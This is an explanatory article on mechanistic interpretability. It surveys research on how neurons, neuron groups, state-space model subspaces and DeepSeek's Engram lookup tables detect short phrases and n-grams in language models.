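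Larger models generally had more detectors of both kinds. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". These are a small minority of its neurons, since each layer has over 35,000. The number of trigrams with their own detector jumped at 30 billion parameters, and each layer mostly covered trigrams that the layers below it did not.

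In these counts, a trigram includes the current token. A neuron that fires on the hyphen in "COVID-" would therefore be a bigram detector. A trigram detector for "COVID-19" would fire on "19", whereas Anthropic's feature fires earlier and helps the model predict "19".

Some neurons that ignore context also meet the rules for trigram detectors. Suppose a neuron fires only on a rare word, and does so every time the word appears. If the word appears 30 times in the sample, each time after a different pair of tokens, those 30 trigrams account for all the neuron's activations, and it fires every time they appear. It therefore counts as a trigram detector even though only the last token matters. Some of the increase with model size could come from neurons like this.

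In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used a stricter comparison on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something quite different when they appear separately. For each, they trained a sparse probe (a simple classifier that can use only a few neurons) to tell the full phrase from text with just one of its two words. A neuron that responds to "security" whether or not "social" comes before it would fail this test.

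They found many single neurons that passed almost perfectly. But on 300 million tokens of ordinary text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". A neuron that seems to respond to only one phrase in a sample of 5 million tokens may therefore have other triggers that the sample was too small to show.

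"Social security" is easier to identify from several neurons together than from one. Suppose three neurons each output 1 on "social security" and 2 on a different unrelated phrase. Each neuron responds more strongly to its unrelated phrase, but the sum of the three is 3 for "social security" and only 2 for each of the others. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. An idealised model of phrase detection in superposition predicts this pattern, which resembles the thresholds that let a neuron respond only when several tokens are present.

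Given these results, the trend in OPT may not mean that larger models detect more phrases. Voita and colleagues counted only phrases with a dedicated neuron, and larger models have more neurons to dedicate. A small model could detect just as many phrases by sharing neurons among them, but the OPT count would exclude those phrases. The probes in Pythia support this interpretation, since they identified compound words about equally well in small and large models.

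The results of both surveys also depend on details of the models. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies layer normalisation at a different point from the others, lacks their sparse pattern. Gurnee and colleagues didn't ablate the compound-word neurons, so their probes show that the information is present but not how much the models' predictions depend on it.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers detect phrases to recombine what the tokeniser split into separate tokens. Once a neuron or group of neurons has recognised "social security" as a unit, later layers can treat it as one concept. A phrase detector in a larger model therefore need not store a continuation, whereas the one-layer model has no later layers, so its features can only affect the next prediction directly.

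### From short patterns to longer ones

Michaelov and colleagues found a similar pattern during training. As models' predictions come to resemble longer n-grams, they move away from shorter ones, and they move further in larger models. The researchers suggest that small models may have to rely more on short n-grams because they have less capacity.

This need not conflict with the larger number of n-gram detectors in large OPT models, because a model can detect "social security" without predicting whatever most often follows it. The detectors that Voita and colleagues counted are in the lower half of each network, so later layers can combine their outputs with other information. Large models may use more short patterns as inputs but rely less on the patterns' most common continuations when making predictions.

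This progression also occurs in models without attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds for each architecture. Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a fixed-size state that they update at each token, instead of attending to earlier tokens. After the first 80 training steps, any two models' log-probabilities for words in the test sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93.

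In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for n-gram detectors in Mamba. They report "subspaces" whose activity correlates with phrases such as "in the end" and "as a result". Most of these subspaces are in early layers in small Mamba models and closer to the middle in larger ones. In GPT-2, their distribution across layers is similar at every model size.

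This is fairly weak evidence for phrase detectors. The smallest Mamba model has 768 subspaces, the same as the width of its activations, so each subspace seems to be a single number in the activations rather than a direction found by a dictionary. The researchers used correlations and didn't ablate the n-gram subspaces. The caption of the supporting figure also refers to single tokens, so it is unclear how many subspaces need more than one token.

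In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, depth seems to change how the model uses short patterns. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) follows such a model through training, as it behaves first like a model with no attention layers and then like a model with one. Some of its heads specialise in multigrams, which include n-grams and looser patterns such as skip-trigrams.

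The paper uses the local learning coefficient to measure how much information each head holds. Researchers estimate this coefficient from how much the loss rises when they slightly perturb the weights. One version uses the predictions of a separate one-layer transformer as its target, so it mainly reflects simple multigrams. When the two-layer model begins to move beyond one-layer behaviour, this version starts to fall for multigram heads in the first layer and rises for heads in the second. The paper interprets this as first-layer heads losing some simple patterns and beginning to pass information to the second layer, forming a multigram circuit.

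The circuit helps the model match nested brackets. After "( [", the next closing bracket should be "]", even though "(" is also open. A skip-trigram that makes ")" more likely whenever "(" appears earlier would be wrong here. Two layers can combine the patterns, so the first layer no longer has to turn each one into a prediction. This model has no MLP, so the result doesn't show that MLP neurons change similarly. But it suggests that the one-layer model's features are partly an early stage of learning that deeper models go beyond.

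### Groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

The surveys of OPT and Pythia mainly show when neurons fire. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead tested which small groups of neurons a prediction depends on. They studied Meta's 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.

They ran 10 million prompts through the model, and at the last token of each prompt they gave every MLP neuron a score:

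a = | h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much the neuron affects that prediction. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together unusually often across prompts. A clustering algorithm then divided the resulting network into groups, or communities, of up to 128 neurons, without any target behaviours specified in advance.

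To test a community on a new prompt, the researchers set some neurons to zero and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the KL divergence:

D = Σ_t p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) is its probability after the change. If the model originally gave a token a probability of 1 and the change cut it to 0.5, D would be 0.69.

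A community has to pass three tests in the same set of layers. Removing the community must change the prediction substantially (D of at least 0.7). Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers must leave the prediction mostly intact (D of at most 0.2). Removing both the community and the other neurons must change the prediction by at least 0.7, because otherwise the layers might not matter for that prompt. In the last two tests, a few "always on" neurons that affect a large share of all predictions stay active.

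One community of six neurons, in six different layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the results were:

| Neurons removed in the six layers | Median D |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except the community and the always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| All except the always-on neurons | 3.15 |

Removing the six neurons had little effect, however, on some common expressions, such as "to give you an", where the next word is "example". The model must be able to complete that phrase without the neurons for the general rule.

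The community is also highly redundant. On prompts where it passed the tests, removing any one of the six neurons barely changed the prediction, although one of them could produce most of the effect alone. If the licence features in Anthropic's model overlap in this way, removing them one at a time could make each seem unimportant even if the model depends on them as a group. Redundancy varies between communities, however. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average D from 0.05 to 7.37.

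For 10.3% of all held-out prompts, some community passed the three tests in at least one layer. The figure was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. With communities of at most 16 neurons, the figure for at least one layer was still about 6.7%.

For a random baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each neuron in its own layer. In a separate run with 1 million prompts, the shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The shuffled coverage may be this high because the researchers try many communities and sets of layers on each prompt, and because a shuffled community can still contain one very influential neuron. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that the neurons in many of the real communities belong together.

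### Phrases without a fixed trigger

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, to sort 5,281 of the communities by what they do. Common phrases were the largest class:

| Class | Share of communities | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
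| All other classes | 26.0% | 14.4% |

The "common phrases" category combines four narrower labels, and only one of them is for a fixed expression. The others cover neurons that, for example, choose between "demand for" and "demand to", or pick a word from several with similar meanings. The paper doesn't report how many communities received each label, so this result doesn't show that storing phrases is the most common use of small groups of neurons.

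The classified communities come from a single setting of the clustering algorithm, which covered 5.7% of held-out prompts. Common phrases therefore account for at most 1.8% of all held-out prompts (31.3% of 5.7%). This upper bound depends on a language model's labels, which the researchers say may be wrong or too broad.

A community that completed a software licence might not be in this class, because the labelling model was told to put licence headers in code comments under code syntax and other boilerplate under templates, and the table counts both as formatting. The search for communities also included 48,000 prompts from famous public-domain texts, to capture memorised passages, but the held-out prompts contain none. The coverage figures are therefore very weak evidence about recitation.

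One of the phrase communities makes "each" more likely when the next words should be "each other". It has six neurons in five layers, from layer 12 to layer 29. After "farmers often come together to help", the model gives "each" a probability of 0.81. Without the six neurons, its top prediction becomes "their", with a probability of 0.67.

This differs from the "COVID-19" feature because the neurons act before any part of the phrase has appeared. The words "to help" can't be enough to trigger them, since "each" would be a poor guess after "the nurse tried to help". The model has to detect that several people are helping one another. Shilov and colleagues say the community promotes "each" only as part of this phrase, though they report no error rate.

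The community of six neurons doesn't do all of this alone. The tests leave attention and all the other layers intact, and even the earliest of the six neurons receives the output of twelve layers below it. Those layers could already have represented the idea that the help is mutual, and the community could then turn that idea into a word. The community may store something closer to a vocabulary entry, which links a meaning to a conventional expression, than to a sequence of text.

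Pythia-70M's German neuron provides a simpler case of a prediction that depends on both context and a prefix. In larger models, the context signal may be spread over more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M but by only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B.

Large models may also have simple prefix detectors. The clustering method favours frequent behaviours and uses only the last token of each prompt, so it can miss mechanisms that involve earlier positions. The "each other" result shows that a neuron group associated with a phrase need not match a prefix, but it doesn't show how common groups that match a prefix are compared with those that don't.

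### Giving the model a phrase table

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a module from the AI company DeepSeek that stores short sequences outside a transformer's ordinary layers, in a large table of n-grams. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), the module is meant to save the significant amount of computation that models otherwise waste on simple vocabulary matching.

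At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens, the last three and so on, up to a fixed limit. It first merges variants of a token, such as upper and lower case. *Memory Grafting* (2026) writes each lookup as

e_{n,k} = E_{n,k}[ φ_{n,k}(g_n) ]

where g_n is the run of the last n tokens. The hash function φ_{n,k} turns those tokens into a row number by fixed arithmetic, and E_{n,k} is a table of learned vectors. For "COVID-", the row could contain a vector that raises the logit of "19". The model doesn't need a neuron to detect the combination, because the two tokens already determine which row it reads.

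The tables can't have a row for every sequence. The 128,000-token vocabulary of the first Engram models allows about 16 billion possible pairs, so different pairs must share rows. Engram therefore looks up each sequence in several tables with different hash functions. Two sequences that share a row in one table will almost never share rows in all the others, so their combined vectors remain distinct. Pythia similarly identifies "social security" from three neurons that each respond to other phrases too.

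Although Engram is built for n-gram lookup, it also uses context beyond the n-gram. It compares the retrieved vector with the model's current hidden state and multiplies the vector's contribution by a gate, a number that is small when the two match poorly. Without the gate, the table would promote the usual continuation even where the context makes it unlikely. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that the gate tends to be larger on names of several tokens and on fixed phrases.

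DeepSeek compared the design with an ordinary model of the same size, 26.7 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLPs, or experts, and run only a few of them for each token. In the new design, it reduced the number of experts from 72 to 55 to make room for 5.7 billion parameters of n-gram tables. The model looks up sequences of two and three tokens in these tables at two points in the network.

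The company later used Engram in a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its n-gram tables hold 196 billion parameters and cover runs of two, three and four tokens. For each token, the model reads 8 rows per run length in each of two modules, or 48 rows. Each row has 256 parameters, so the model reads 12,288 of the 196 billion, about one in 16 million.

In Anthropic's one-layer model, the MLP's two weight matrices have 131,072 entries (2 × 128 × 512), and the model normally uses all of them at every position, so it checks for "COVID-" even in a cooking recipe. Adding neurons to an ordinary MLP to detect more phrases would increase the computation for every token, while adding rows to a table would not. The row numbers depend only on the input text, so the computer can fetch the rows from slower, cheaper memory before the model needs them.

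Engram also doesn't need attention to bring the earlier tokens together first. Its phrases share rows in a table instead of neurons, but it uses much more memory.

*NGM* (2026) lists several similar designs from other developers, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which also combines hashed n-grams with a gate. It then proposes one that builds n-gram vectors from a trained model's token embeddings, with no extra training. This interest suggests that matching short sequences takes up substantial capacity in large models, but it doesn't show how many neurons an ordinary model uses for it. A model with a table might improve simply because it can store more phrases.

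If the table does take over work from the MLPs, a search for neuron communities should find fewer phrase groups in DeepSeek's 26.7-billion-parameter Engram model than in an ordinary model of the same size. Longer patterns would still need the other layers. If each word is one token, a table of four-token runs could supply "PURPOSE" after "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR", but it could not supply a magazine's name that last appeared 40 tokens earlier.
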